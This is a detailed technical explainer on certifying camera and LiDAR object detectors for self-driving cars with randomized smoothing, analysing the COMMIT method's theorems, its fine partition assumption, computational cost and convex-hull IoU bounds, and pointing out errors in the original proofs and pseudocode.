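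The usual remedy is to add noise to the training data as well. Huang and colleagues trained one set of detectors with noise of 0.25 and another with 0.5, using 3,500 simulated frames. The smoothed detectors in their tables therefore differ from the originals in both the noisy training and the use of medians, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, note that training with noise takes more computation, can reduce accuracy on clean data and rules out certifying an already trained network as it is.

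Chiang and colleagues left the detector unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it, a separate network that removes most of the noise. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the detector together form one function. They tested this on 5,000 images with YOLOv3, a widely used detector for ordinary photographs. Its average precision was 48.7% without smoothing. With smoothing, it was 32.0% with the denoiser and 9.5% without it. Certified average precision, which counts only boxes whose IoU provably stays above 0.5, was 4.2% with the denoiser and 0.4% without it.

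A better base detector did not give a better smoothed one in these tests. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN were both slightly more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified precision was less than half of YOLOv3's. The low certified figures are probably also due to loose bounds, since Chiang and colleagues' best smoothed detector lost only 1.1% of its recall (the share of objects found) when they attacked it.

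### How much noise to add

Huang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 for rotation and σ = 0.5 for distance, saying only that they chose these values to make certification easier. A larger σ makes a distortion smaller relative to the noise. For an input change of 0.25, for instance, the guarantee uses the 16th percentile of the noisy scores at σ = 0.25 and the 31st at σ = 0.5. But the scores usually spread out more at the larger σ, so the 31st percentile there may be a lower score than the 16th percentile at σ = 0.25.

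The two effects cancel exactly when the score changes in proportion to the input, by k per unit of distance in the steepest direction. The noisy scores then follow a bell curve with standard deviation kσ. An input change of length d lowers the bound by d/σ standard deviations, which is kσ × d/σ = kd and doesn't depend on σ. More noise helps when the score is high almost everywhere but has narrow dips, since few noisy copies land in a dip, but it hurts when it hides the car.

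The LiDAR points may explain why distance needs more noise. Suppose 1,000 points lie on the car ahead, and each moves 1 cm when the car moves 1 cm farther away, the step size in *COMMIT*'s distance tests. The point cloud then changes by 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32 m. This alone gives ε ≈ 1.26 and the 10th percentile at σp = 0.25, and ε ≈ 0.63 and the 26th percentile at σp = 0.5. A LiDAR with more beams increases the distortion, which grows with the square root of the number of points.

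The noise is very large if the coordinates are in metres, as the distances and box sizes in *COMMIT* suggest. It moves each point by 40 cm on average with σp = 0.25 and by 80 cm with σp = 0.5, while the nuScenes LiDAR is accurate to 2 cm. At σp = 0.5, the flat rear of a car becomes a cloud about 2 m deep and one road point in six ends up more than half a metre above the road, which is unlike anything a working LiDAR records.

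A detector can still locate a large object in such data, because the errors of different points are independent and partly cancel. The average position of 1,000 points with an error of 0.5 m each is accurate to about 1.6 cm. Small objects are much harder to locate because they return fewer points, and noise of 0.5 m in each direction blurs a pedestrian beyond recognition. The image noise is also severe, since σx = 0.5 is half the difference between black and white if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

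Changing σ also changes the detector being certified. Detectors smoothed at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 give different outputs, and in *COMMIT* they also have different base networks. The main results for rotation and for distance therefore apply to two different versions of each detector, while a car would have to run one version or use the extra computation to run both. An appendix to the preprint repeats the rotation tests at σ = 0.5, the level used for distance.

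### Matching boxes across noisy copies

Taking the median of a car's distance over 1,000 noisy copies requires knowing which box in each copy belongs to that car. With only one vehicle ahead, *COMMIT* can take the highest score among all boxes with the right label. This would be unsafe on a busy road. If the detector missed the car ahead but reported a parked car with a confidence of 0.95, the highest score would still be 0.95, and the certificate would give no guarantee about the car ahead.

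With several objects, the order of the boxes matters. If the detector lists two cars in most copies but misses the first one in some, the second car moves up to first place in those copies, and the median for first place mixes the positions of two cars. Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the boxes into bins, by label and by position in a 3 × 3 grid over the image, and sorting the boxes within each bin by position. A missed dog then cannot affect the list of cars. They fill empty places with infinity, so an object missing from too many copies has an infinite upper bound and gets no certificate.

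They treat the label as one more number to bound and certify it only if its lower and upper bounds are equal. The order of the boxes had a large effect on their results, all of which used the denoiser:

| Bins | Sorted by | Average precision | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | score | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| label | position | 29.8% | 3.3% |
| position | position | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| label and position | position | 32.0% | 4.2% |

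Huang and colleagues say that extending *COMMIT* to several objects is straightforward, and refer to this method. The proof carries over, but the table suggests that the certificates would be much weaker. A changing pose adds another difficulty, because an object can cross from one bin into another as it moves, and near the border it will fall into different bins in different noisy copies.

Smoothing needs no special treatment for the pruning of overlapping boxes, because the pruning happens inside the function that the theorem treats as a black box, but pruning is an obstacle for methods that limit a network's sensitivity layer by layer. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) presents an image detector in which most layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs. This detector needs no noise and only one run per image, and it resisted attacks better than the standard version.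 But the part that predicts the boxes is unconstrained, and the detector has no certificates. Lébé and colleagues attribute the difficulty of such guarantees to pruning, matching by IoU and the prediction of box coordinates.

### The cost of running it in a car

The certificate applies to the smoothed detector, so the car has to run the smoothed detector. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies per image and state that their detector therefore took 2,000 times as much computation to run. *COMMIT* uses 1,000 copies for each pose during certification. With that many copies per scan, a LiDAR that scans 20 times a second would require 20,000 runs of the base detector every second. Half a minute of driving would require as many runs as certifying one whole rotation scene.

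Huang and colleagues say that most of the computation for certification happens before deployment and that running the smoothed detector afterwards is efficient. They are right about certification, because the car doesn't have to repeat it. The efficiency claim is hard to accept for a real-time system unless the detector uses far fewer copies. A powerful processor can handle many copies at once because they don't depend on one another, but the total amount of computation stays the same.

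Using fewer copies weakens the guarantee by making the estimate of the median less accurate. With 100 copies, the sample median is above the true 40th percentile about 97% of the time. One could allow for this by certifying the 40th percentile instead of the median. At ε = 0.5, the bound would then use the 23rd percentile instead of the 31st. Every frame would still have a small chance of error.

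Lin and colleagues report that certifying a single input for a classifier typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network, and they propose a method that needs only one. It approximates the network's response to noise with a linear formula, so Gaussian noise on the input becomes approximately Gaussian noise on the class scores. The method then draws its random samples from a simple distribution over the class probabilities, which takes very little computation. It was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing on small computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4, and it did not need training with noise.

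The method is not yet a replacement for use with detectors. It produces class probabilities and has no equivalent for box coordinates. Its statistical bound covers the error from sampling the simple distribution, but the guarantee for the real network also depends on how well the straight-line formula describes that network. The formula is meant for small noise, but in a *COMMIT* image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × √16,704 ≈ 32.

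### Noise shaped to the data

Most of the noise in ordinary smoothing simulates changes that never occur, such as every pixel varying independently. Several recent methods add more noise where the data vary and less elsewhere. Hong and colleagues train small networks to choose a noise level for each pixel, and report that certified accuracy at large radii is up to 182.6% higher than with earlier methods.

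Niazi and colleagues derive the noise from similar images instead. For each input, they find its 500 nearest neighbours in a dataset, compute the main directions in which these differ, and add noise only along those directions. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid that is long in the directions of common variation. At σ = 0.5, the smile classifier kept a certified accuracy of 92% with this noise, compared with 45% with ordinary noise. However, the comparison favours the method because its σ multiplies the natural variation among the neighbours. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their variance is at most 0.25, so the same σ means much less total noise.

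The certificate covers only changes that lie entirely within the chosen directions. This is a problem for a turning car, even though its images follow a single curve and a simulator can supply as many neighbouring images as needed. An image at an angle between two rendered ones would generally lie slightly outside those directions, and the theorem would then give no guarantee unless one also added some noise in every other direction.

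Noise that depends on the input also creates a problem at run time. Niazi and colleagues compute the shape of the noise from the original image and keep it fixed while the image changes. A car on the road has only the changed image and would compute a different noise shape, so it would run a different smoothed classifier from the certified one. *COMMIT* avoids this problem because σx and σp are the same for every pose.

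## Bounding the confidence score over a whole range of poses

A turn from −30° to 30° changes the sensor data far too much for a single percentile bound. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the range into hundreds of small intervals, bound the confidence score in each one and keep the lowest bound.

### The procedure for one scene

The intervals match the simulator's grid: 600 of 0.1° for rotation and 500 of 1 cm for distance. The method goes through the same steps for every interval:

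1. Render the image and the point cloud at both ends of the interval, for instance at 10.0° and 10.1°.
2. Measure the distance between the two images and between the two point clouds, and combine them into the normalised distortion ε.
3. Make 1,000 noisy copies of the input at the left end, run the base detector on each and sort the confidence scores.
4. Choose a score far enough down this list to be a safe lower bound for the whole interval.

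The lowest of the 600 bounds holds for the whole range. If it is at least 0.8, the scene counts as certified at the usual detection threshold.

Suppose the two images differ by 0.1 and the two point clouds by 0.075, with both noise levels at 0.25. Then ε = √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, and the smoothed detector's score anywhere in the interval is at least the 31st percentile of the noisy scores at 10.0°. With 1,000 noisy copies, the safe choice for that percentile is the 254th lowest score. If that score is 0.83, the smoothed detector's confidence is at least 0.83 at every angle from 10.0° to 10.1°, including angles that were not rendered.

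A scene fails certification if the bound for even one interval is below the threshold. For example, at a threshold of 0.8, a scene fails if 599 intervals have bounds above 0.85 and one has a bound of 0.79. The separate bounds still show at which angle the proof fails, and they allow a certificate for the angles on either side. A certificate for turns of up to 30° also covers turns of up to 10°, so the narrower ranges need no extra runs of the detector.

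### Theorem 1 and Lemma 2

Write H(q, z) for the q-th percentile of the noisy scores when the car is in pose z. The smoothed detector returns H(0.5, z). Let z₁, z₂ and so on be the poses at which the method samples noisy copies. Theorem 1 states that for every pose z in the range S,

H(q, z) ≥ min over i of H(q₋, zᵢ), where q₋ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²))

The square root is the normalised distortion ε, and the theorem defines the image distortion in it as

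Mx = max over z in S of ( min over i of ‖Tx(x, z) − Tx(x, zᵢ)‖ )

where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. The inner minimum takes a pose z and finds the sampled pose with the most similar image. The outer maximum finds the pose for which even the most similar image is farthest away. Every image in the range therefore lies within Mx of a sampled one. Mp is the same quantity for the point clouds.

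The percentile bound then applies between z and the nearby sampled pose. The theorem has to hold for every z, so it uses the minimum of these bounds over all the sampled poses.

Besides the corrections to its proof, the theorem needs a small change in these definitions. Mx and Mp each use their own nearest pose. The image at z may be closest to the one at z₁ while the point cloud is closest to the one at z₂, so there may be no single sampled pose within both distances, though the proof assumes there is. Requiring the same i for both sensors fixes this. The procedure above already uses the same i, because it compares both the image and the point cloud with those at the left end of the interval.

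Nobody can compute Mx by rendering alone, because it is a maximum over infinitely many poses. Lemma 2 replaces it with a finite calculation. For a single parameter, divide the range from l to u into K intervals of width w = (u − l)/K, with grid points zₖ = l + kw. If w is no larger than a certain threshold τ, then

Mx ≤ max over k from 0 to K − 1 of ‖Tx(x, zₖ₊₁) − Tx(x, zₖ)‖

and the same holds for Mp. For rotation, this takes 601 renderings and 600 distances per sensor.

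The threshold τ comes from the fine partition assumption, which is that within any range narrower than τ, no two inputs differ more than those at the range's extreme points. With one parameter, the extreme points are the two ends. The lemma follows because any pose z lies in some interval, and by the assumption the input at z differs from the input at the left end by no more than the inputs at the two ends differ from each other.

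Read literally, the theorem and the lemma apply the largest distortion found in any interval to every interval. The pseudocode in the appendices, *COMMIT Certifying Robust Supplementary Material*, computes ε for each interval separately. This is also valid, because one can apply the theorem to each interval on its own, and it gives better bounds. For example, if ε is 1.5 in one of 600 intervals and 0.25 in the rest, the literal version uses the 39th lowest score in every interval, while the pseudocode uses it only in that one interval and uses the 343rd lowest in the others.

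### From the percentile to an observed score

To replace the theorem's exact percentile with one of 1,000 observed scores, COMMIT uses a rule from Chiang and colleagues.

In the example with ε = 0.5, the relevant share is q₋ = Φ(−0.5) = 0.3085. Each noisy score has probability 0.3085 of being at or below t, the true percentile at that share. As in the coin-toss argument for the median, the number of scores at or below t follows a binomial distribution, with a mean of 308.5 and a standard deviation of 14.6.

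The 254th lowest score can be above t only if no more than 253 scores are at or below t. The probability of this is 0.0064%. The corresponding probability for the 255th lowest score is 0.0085%. The method allows a failure probability of 0.05/600, or 0.0083%, per interval, so the 254th lowest score is the highest that meets this limit.

Scores picked by their place in a sorted list are called order statistics. The table shows the results of the same argument for other distortions, again with 1,000 copies and 600 intervals. The results in the last column hold if the point cloud does not change and the image noise is 0.25.

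| ε | Percentile required | Certified score, counted from the lowest | Image distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 441st | 0 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 343rd | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 254th | 0.13 |
| 1 | 16 | 117th | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 39th | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 7th | 0.50 |
| 2.35 | 0.94 | lowest | 0.59 |

The third column also shows how many low scores are allowed. At ε = 0.5, the interval still passes if the base detector scores below 0.8 on up to 253 of the 1,000 copies. At ε = 2, the limit is six. The less reliable a detector is under noise, the narrower the intervals must be to certify it.

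The pseudocode for choosing the score uses α in two senses. The function is called with α set to the failure probability divided by the number of intervals, but it then compares against 1 − α, which is correct only if α is a confidence level such as 95%, as it is in the work of Chiang and colleagues. Run as written at ε = 0.5, the function would pick roughly the 364th lowest score, which is almost certainly above the required percentile and so is not a lower bound. The correct rule is easy to restore, but the pseudocode alone does not show whether the published results used it.

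### Dividing the failure probability among the intervals

The certificate for a scene combines 600 statistical statements, and one unlucky sample can make it false. If each interval's bound had a 5% chance of being wrong, about 30 of the 600 could be wrong. With independent samples, the chance that all 600 were right would be 0.95⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100 trillion.

Dividing α by the number of intervals prevents this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most 600 × 0.05/600 = 0.05. This holds whether or not the intervals' samples are independent.

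Such a strict requirement has surprisingly little effect on which score is safe to use. For a single interval with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the 285th lowest score would be safe. With 600 intervals it is the 254th, only 31 places lower, because the tails of the binomial distribution fall off quickly.

The 5% chance of error applies to each scene separately, so in the worst case an average of about three of the 62 rotation scenes could be falsely certified. The real number is probably much smaller, because a wrong bound produces a false certificate only if the actual score is below the threshold. The 5% also covers only sampling error, not the possibility that the fine partition assumption is wrong.

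### How much change an interval can contain

When ε is large enough, even the lowest of the 1,000 scores can't serve as a lower bound with the required confidence. The lowest score is above the true percentile if no copy scores at or below that percentile, which happens with probability (1 − q₋)¹⁰⁰⁰. This probability must be at most 1/12,000, so q₋ must be at least 0.00935, which corresponds to ε ≈ 2.35. For larger ε, the function returns minus infinity, meaning it cannot certify the scene, even if the detector is perfect on every noisy copy.

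At a noise level of 0.25, the largest permitted image distortion is 2.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.59, if the point cloud does not change. If the image's 16,704 colour values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 0.59 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.59/√16,704 ≈ 0.0046, or about 1.2 of the usual 255 grey levels. Changes concentrated in a few pixels can be larger, but a single pixel that turns from black to white within one interval alone produces a distortion of √3 ≈ 1.73, about three times the limit.

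How much the image changes between two nearby poses depends on how the simulator renders edges. A turn of 0.1° moves the corners of a car 4 m long and 2 m wide by about 4 mm. If the image is 87 pixels wide and covers a field of view of 90°, one pixel spans about 23 cm at a distance of 10 m, so the edge moves by less than a fiftieth of a pixel. A renderer that blends colours along edges would change the edge pixels slightly. One that gives each pixel the colour of the point at its centre would leave most edge pixels unchanged but change a few completely, which could make certification impossible.

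Using more noisy copies raises the limit only slowly. With 10,000 copies per interval instead of 1,000, the largest permitted ε rises from 2.35 to 3.11. Narrower intervals are a better use of the same computation. If ε is 1, for example, the certified score is the 117th lowest of 1,000, or 11.7% of the way up the list. Doubling the number of copies only raises it to the 257th lowest of 2,000, or 12.9%. Halving the width of the intervals also doubles the number of runs, but if it also halves the distortion, the certified score becomes the 252nd lowest of 1,000, or 25%.

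Sampling in the middle of each interval would improve the bound further without any extra detector runs. The method samples at one end, so the farthest pose is a full interval away, whereas every pose is within half an interval of the middle. This change would require rendering the middle pose too and measuring its distance from both ends. If the input changes in proportion to the angle, ε would drop by half, for instance from 2 to 1, and the certified score would rise from the 7th lowest to the 117th. The appendices include sampling at a random point in the interval, but still use the full distance between the ends. With hard edges the gain would be smaller, because the number of changed pixels grows in proportion to the angle, while the Euclidean distance grows only with the square root of that number.

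### What certification costs

For one rotation scene, the method runs the detector 600 × 1,000 = 600,000 times. A distance scene takes 500,000 runs. With 62 scenes of each kind, each detector needs about 68 million runs, and the five detectors in the published tests need about 341 million in total. At 20 runs a second, the rate at which the nuScenes LiDAR scans, one rotation scene would take more than eight hours, and all 62 would take about three weeks. The runs are independent, so several processors can share them.

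The search for failures does not necessarily take less computation. It tests 6,000 angles per scene, and testing the smoothed detector at each angle requires many noisy copies. The appendices say that around 100 copies is usual for a smoothed detector, and with that many the search also needs 600,000 runs.

In the 2024 preprint, Huang and colleagues tested whether narrower intervals would help. For 15 scenes with a blue car, they compared intervals of 0.1° with a division of each range into 600 equal parts. For turns of up to 10° either way, these parts are only 0.033° wide, and for turns of up to 20° they are 0.067° wide. The certified detection rates of all four detectors in the preprint stayed exactly the same at every threshold. (For turns of up to 30°, both divisions are identical, so that comparison shows nothing.)

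A threefold reduction in ε would have a large effect if ε were near its limit. At 0.1°, either the distortion is already small compared with the noise, or most scores are so far from the thresholds that a better bound makes no difference. With only 15 scenes, changes that affect a few per cent of cases would also go unnoticed. But the result suggests that 0.1° is fine enough for the bounds to be tight, and that wider intervals might give nearly the same certificates with less computation. The validity of the bounds at that width still depends on the fine partition assumption.

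### What the fine partition assumption requires

The images of a turning car form a path, and the assumption is that each interval is too short for that path to turn back toward its start. On a circular track, for example, a walker's straight-line distance from the starting point grows for the first half of the lap and then shrinks. The two ends of a walk are therefore its farthest-apart points if it covers less than half a lap, but after nearly a whole lap the ends are close together even though the walker has been much farther away.

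If an image changes smoothly and never stops changing, some threshold τ always exists, because a short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. The assumption is therefore quite plausible for some unknown, tiny τ, but the certificates require τ to be at least 0.1° for rotation and 1 cm for distance, for both the images and the point clouds. Huang and colleagues call the assumption mild, acknowledge that it is hard to prove, and give no value for τ.

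Anything that appears and disappears within one interval can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the sun's reflection in a window brightens one pixel by half the full scale in all three colours, but only between 10.03° and 10.06°. The images at 10.0° and 10.1° do not show the brighter pixel and differ by, say, 0.2, so the method computes ε = 0.8 and uses a score near the 21st percentile. But the image at 10.05° differs from the one at 10.0° by about 0.87, so the true ε is about 3.5, and no bound based on 1,000 copies is valid. The certificate therefore includes an angle that the proof does not cover, although the detector may still work there.

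Thin parts of the car can do the same to the LiDAR scan. The bodywork near the corners moves by up to 4 mm in one interval, so a laser beam can enter and leave a narrow gap between two panels before the next rendering. The measured range then jumps and returns, but the jump doesn't appear in the renderings at either end of the interval.

The assumption also requires the sensor data to depend on the pose alone. Real recordings don't meet this condition, because two scans of a motionless scene differ slightly. If each measured range has an error of 2 cm, the accuracy of the nuScenes LiDAR, the same point differs by about 2.8 cm between two scans. Over 1,000 points, this gives an ℓ2 distance of about 0.9 m, or ε ≈ 3.6 at a noise level of 0.25. Narrower pose intervals would not remove this difference, because it occurs even when the pose does not change. A simulator avoids the problem only if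 it adds no random sensor noise and keeps everything else in the scene still.

### The published check

Huang and colleagues tested the assumption by plotting distances between images. They chose random spans of 0.06° for rotation and 0.07 m for distance, and picked random pairs of poses within each span, between 0.001 and 0.05 apart (in degrees or metres). No pair's images differed more than the images at the two ends of its span, and they concluded that the assumption was "empirically confirmed".

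The check is much narrower than the claim it supports. The plots cover six of the 15 locations, always with buildings and without pedestrians, and show only image distances. Point clouds are not checked, even though four of the five detectors use LiDAR and abrupt jumps are more likely in point clouds.

The spans checked also have the wrong width. For rotation, the check covers 0.06°, but the certified intervals are 0.1° wide, so a path that has not doubled back after 0.06° may still do so before 0.1°.

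For distance, the tested span is 7 cm and the certified interval is 1 cm, which makes the test easier to pass. The confidence scores at the ends of a 7 cm span usually differ much more than those at the ends of a 1 cm interval, so they can bound a brief disturbance that the scores at the ends of the shorter interval would not. Random pairs may also miss a disturbance that covers only a small part of the span.

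The units in the plots are also unclear. The horizontal axes, labelled "Interval size", run to 10 for rotation and to 1 for distance, with no unit given. The vertical axes, which show image distance, run to 6 for rotation. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, an image distance of 6 would mean ε = 24, and certification would be impossible. The image distances are probably in grey levels from 0 to 255. A distance of 6 would then equal 0.024 on the 0-to-1 scale and add less than 0.1 to ε, which would fit the finding that narrower intervals hardly change the results.

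A far better check would compare the left end of each certified interval with the nine intermediate poses that the search for failures already covers, since its poses are 0.01° apart. This would test exactly the condition the lemma requires, in all 62 rotation scenes and for both sensors, with about 335,000 comparisons per sensor and no further runs of the detector. It would still test only selected poses, but one could add a margin for the poses in between, for instance by doubling ε. For an interval with ε = 0.5, that would lower the certified score from the 254th to the 117th.

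### Replacing the assumption with a proof

Removing the assumption requires a proven bound on how far the input can move within each interval. For images, this bound can be computed from the lowest and highest values each pixel can take in the interval. It is the square root of the sum of the squares of each pixel's largest possible difference from its value at the left end. This bound replaces the distance between the two ends, and the rest of the certificate stays the same.

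Several recent methods compute such limits, including *Abstract Rendering* (2025) for moving cameras, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) for scenes divided into separate objects, and *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) for a target whose pose is uncertain. The limits would have to be very tight. An uncertainty of one grey level in every colour value gives ε ≈ 2, which leaves only the 7th lowest score, and two grey levels rule out certification. A fusion detector also needs a proved limit for the laser scan, where a beam's measured distance can jump by many metres when the beam moves off the edge of the car.

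### Which box the score belongs to

COMMIT takes the highest confidence among all boxes labelled as a vehicle, so the certified score need not belong to the car ahead. This makes certificates easier to obtain than they would be under the stated detection goal.

The highest score may come from different boxes in different copies. Suppose the detector finds the car ahead with a confidence of 0.9 in 400 of 1,000 copies. In another 400, it misses the car but labels a bench beside the road as a vehicle, also with a confidence of 0.9. In the remaining 200, it reports nothing. At ε = 0.5, the certified score is the 254th lowest, which is 0.9, so the interval passes. But the detector found the car in only 40% of the copies, so the median of the car's own scores is 0.

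This problem may be rare in COMMIT's test scenes. Their description lists the colour of the car ahead and whether there are buildings or pedestrians, but no other vehicles, so a competing box would have to be a false detection. The results for FocalsConv, one of the fusion detectors, also suggest that the problem is rare. Its confidence is certified at 0.8 in all 62 scenes for turns of up to 30°. In every scene, the search found an angle at which the smoothed box's IoU with the true box was below 0.5, but never an angle at which it was below 0.3, so the boxes were inaccurate but on or near the right car.

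In ordinary traffic, the certificate would need a stricter score. One could count only boxes whose centres lie within, for example, 2 m of the car's true position, which the simulator provides. The theorem treats the detector and this filter together as one black box, so the proof still holds as long as the filter stays the same throughout each interval. One could apply the filter to the existing outputs without running the detector again. On the road, the true position is unknown, so the system would have to divide the area ahead into fixed cells and compute a smoothed score for each, much as Chiang and colleagues do with their bins.

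## Bounding how well the predicted box overlaps the real one

The example of FocalsConv shows that a detector can report a car with high confidence and still put its box in the wrong place. The reverse happens with SECOND, a LiDAR-only detector. In every scene, the search found a rotation of at most 20° that pushed the smoothed confidence below 0.8, but it found none that pushed the smoothed box's IoU below 0.5. Neither confidence nor IoU bounds the other, so each needs its own proof.

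Some verification work checks only the detector's confidence in its prediction. The object-detection task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a reduced version of the image detector YOLOv2, which proposes 845 boxes for a 52 by 52 pixel image. A tool has to prove that at least one box still predicts the same object with confidence above a threshold, but the stated property sets no minimum IoU.

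To bound the IoU, Huang and colleagues first find an interval for each of the seven numbers that describe the box, then calculate the lowest IoU that any box within those intervals could have.

### An interval for each of the seven numbers

The percentile bound gives each of the seven numbers a lower and an upper limit. At ε = 0.5, these are the 254th lowest and 254th highest of the 1,000 noisy values. If the limits for the car's length are 3.9 m and 4.1 m, the smoothed length stays between them throughout the 0.1° interval.

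If the noisy predictions follow a bell curve, the two limits lie about 0.7 standard deviations on either side of the median at ε = 0.5, 1.2 at ε = 1 and 2.5 at ε = 2.

The paper's Theorem 3 takes the lowest of the lower limits and the highest of the upper limits over all sampled poses. For a car that moves from 10 to 15 m away, the interval for its distance would be about 5 m long, longer than the car, so it would give no useful bound on IoU. The pseudocode avoids this by calculating a separate IoU bound for each small interval of poses and keeping the lowest. Working interval by interval is necessary for the IoU bound, whereas it only tightened the result for the confidence score.

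Turning a box by 180° changes its yaw but not the space it occupies. If a detector confuses the front and back of the car in 30% of the noisy copies, the yaw in those copies is wrong by 180°, and the yaw interval at ε = 0.5 can span half a turn. The IoU bound is then zero, even if all 1,000 boxes occupy nearly the same space. Reducing every yaw to a 180° range before sorting would prevent this, provided the ends of that range are far from the car's actual heading.

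### The convex hull on the ground plane

Seen from above, the predicted box is a rectangle whose centre, size and yaw each lie within a known interval. COMMIT encloses every such rectangle in one polygon.

It does this corner by corner. Let d = ½√(w² + l²) be the distance from the centre of the box to a corner, and φ = arctan(l/w) the angle that fixes the corner's direction. One corner then has the coordinates

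(cx + d cos(r + φ), cz + d sin(r + φ))

and the other three have similar formulas. COMMIT finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over the intervals for cx, cz and r. These four values define an upright rectangle that contains every possible position of that corner. For a car 4 m long and 1.8 m wide, with a known centre and a yaw uncertain by ±5°, the front corner on one side lies between 0.72 and 1.07 m from the centre sideways, and between 1.91 and 2.07 m lengthwise.

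The four corners of the box give four such rectangles. Their convex hull is the smallest polygon without dents that contains all four. Any box within the intervals has its corners inside the hull, so the whole box lies inside it.

### Theorem 4

Write G for the true box's rectangle on the ground, and h, w and l for its true height, width and length. The subscripts − and + mark the lower and upper limits of the predicted values. C₋ is the hull for a box of the smallest predicted width and length, and C₊ the hull for the largest. With |C \ G| for the area of C that lies outside G, Theorem 4 states that every box within the intervals satisfies

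IoU ≥ h₁ (l₋w₋ − |C₋ \ G|) / [hwl + h₊w₊l₊ − h₂ (l₊w₊ − |C₊ \ G|)]

The numerator is a lower limit on the volume that the two boxes share. The smallest predicted box has a ground area of l₋w₋. Since the box lies inside C₋, at most |C₋ \ G| of that area is outside G, so at least l₋w₋ − |C₋ \ G| overlaps G. Multiplying this overlap by h₁, the smallest possible vertical overlap, gives the lower limit.

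The denominator is an upper limit on the volume that the boxes cover together. It equals the true volume plus the largest predicted volume, minus the smallest volume that these two boxes can share.

The vertical overlap is easier to handle because the boxes don't tilt. If D is the largest possible distance between the predicted and the true centre height, then

h₁ = max(0, min{h, h₋, (h + h₋)/2 − D})

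and h₂ is the same with h₊ in place of h₋. Suppose the car is 1.5 m high, the predicted height lies between 1.4 and 1.6 m, and the centre may be 0.1 m too high or too low. Then h₁ = 1.35 m and h₂ = 1.45 m.

The proof in the preprint by Huang and colleagues subtracts the smallest possible area outside G where it should subtract the largest. This error is harmless because the next line replaces the area with |C \ G|, which is large enough in either case.

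An error in the pseudocode matters more. The union is largest when the predicted box is at the height where it overlaps the true box least, but the printed function for the union uses the end of the height interval nearer to the true centre. Suppose the predicted box has the right size and ground position, but its centre may be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 m too high. The pseudocode then gives a lower bound of 0.87 on the IoU, although a box 0.2 m too high has an IoU of only 0.76, which is the bound the theorem gives. It is unclear from the pseudocode whether the program used for the published results has the same error.

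### A worked example

Suppose the predicted box for a car 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high has exactly the right size, vertical position and yaw, but its centre is uncertain by ±0.2 m lengthwise and ±0.1 m sideways.

The hull is a rectangle of 4.4 by 2.0 m, with an area of 8.8 m². The true rectangle covers 7.2 m², so 1.6 m² of the hull lies outside it. By Theorem 4, the bases of the two boxes overlap by at least 7.2 − 1.6 = 5.6 m², which gives a shared volume of at least 8.4 m³. The combined volume of the boxes is at most 10.8 + 10.8 − 8.4 = 13.2 m³, so the lower bound on their intersection over union is 8.4/13.2 ≈ 0.64.

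In the true worst case, the box is 0.2 m too far forward and 0.1 m too far to one side. It overlaps the true rectangle by 3.8 × 1.7 = 6.46 m², and the two together cover 7.94 m², so the IoU is 0.81.

The difference arises because the hull extends beyond the true box on all four sides, whereas a box of fixed size can't slide both forwards and backwards at once. The formula subtracts all of the hull's extra area, 1.6 m², but the worst box that can occur has only 0.74 m² outside the true one.

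Uncertainty about size loosens the bound in another way. If only the length is uncertain, between 3.8 and 4.2 m, the formula divides the shortest box's intersection with the real box by the longest box's union with it. This gives 0.90, although every box in the interval has an IoU of at least 0.95. These losses add up. With the height uncertainty from the previous example, the bound for the displaced box falls from 0.64 to 0.53, while the true worst case is 0.72.

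The bound also depends on which way the car faces, because the intervals for the centre are aligned with the sensors' axes. If the car stands at 30° and its centre is uncertain by the same ±0.2 m forwards and ±0.1 m sideways, the hull has 2.4 m² outside the true rectangle instead of 1.6 m². The bound is then 0.50, while the true worst case is 0.77. This may partly explain why certified IoU rates fall at larger angles even where the search finds hardly any failures.

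### Why high thresholds are out of reach

If the predicted box has the correct size and height, certifying an IoU of v requires the part of its rectangle outside the true rectangle to have at most (1 − v)/(1 + v) of the true rectangle's area. For the car above, this limit is 2.4 m² at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.8 m² at 0.8. The table shows how much uncertainty this allows if everything else is exact.

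| IoU threshold | Length direction, by the hull | Length direction, in fact | Yaw, by the hull | Yaw, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.67 m | ±1.33 m | ±7.2° | ±40° |
| 0.6 | ±0.50 m | ±1.00 m | ±5.4° | ±29° |
| 0.7 | ±0.35 m | ±0.71 m | ±3.8° | ±19° |
| 0.8 | ±0.22 m | ±0.44 m | ±2.4° | ±11° |

For an error in position, the hull has about twice as much area outside the true rectangle as a single box with that error. For an error in yaw, it has four to six times as much. When a box turns, each corner moves along an arc, so it can't reach its extreme sideways and lengthwise positions at the same time. The hull includes that combination anyway, because it uses the upright rectangle around the arc. It also has to cover turns in both directions. With a yaw uncertainty of ±5°, 1.67 m² of the hull lies outside the true rectangle, compared with 0.39 m² for a box actually turned by 5°.

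At a threshold of 0.8, an uncertainty of 2.4° in yaw leaves no room for any other error. The preprint reports no certificate at that threshold for any detector, in either the rotation or the distance tests, although for turns of up to 10° the search found that the smoothed version of CLOCs stayed above 0.8 in 98% of scenes. In the comparison with 15 scenes, narrower pose intervals changed only one IoU rate, raising FocalsConv's from 0% to 13% at a threshold of 0.3 for turns of up to 20°. The hull is therefore a likely cause of much of the gap between the certificates and the search results.

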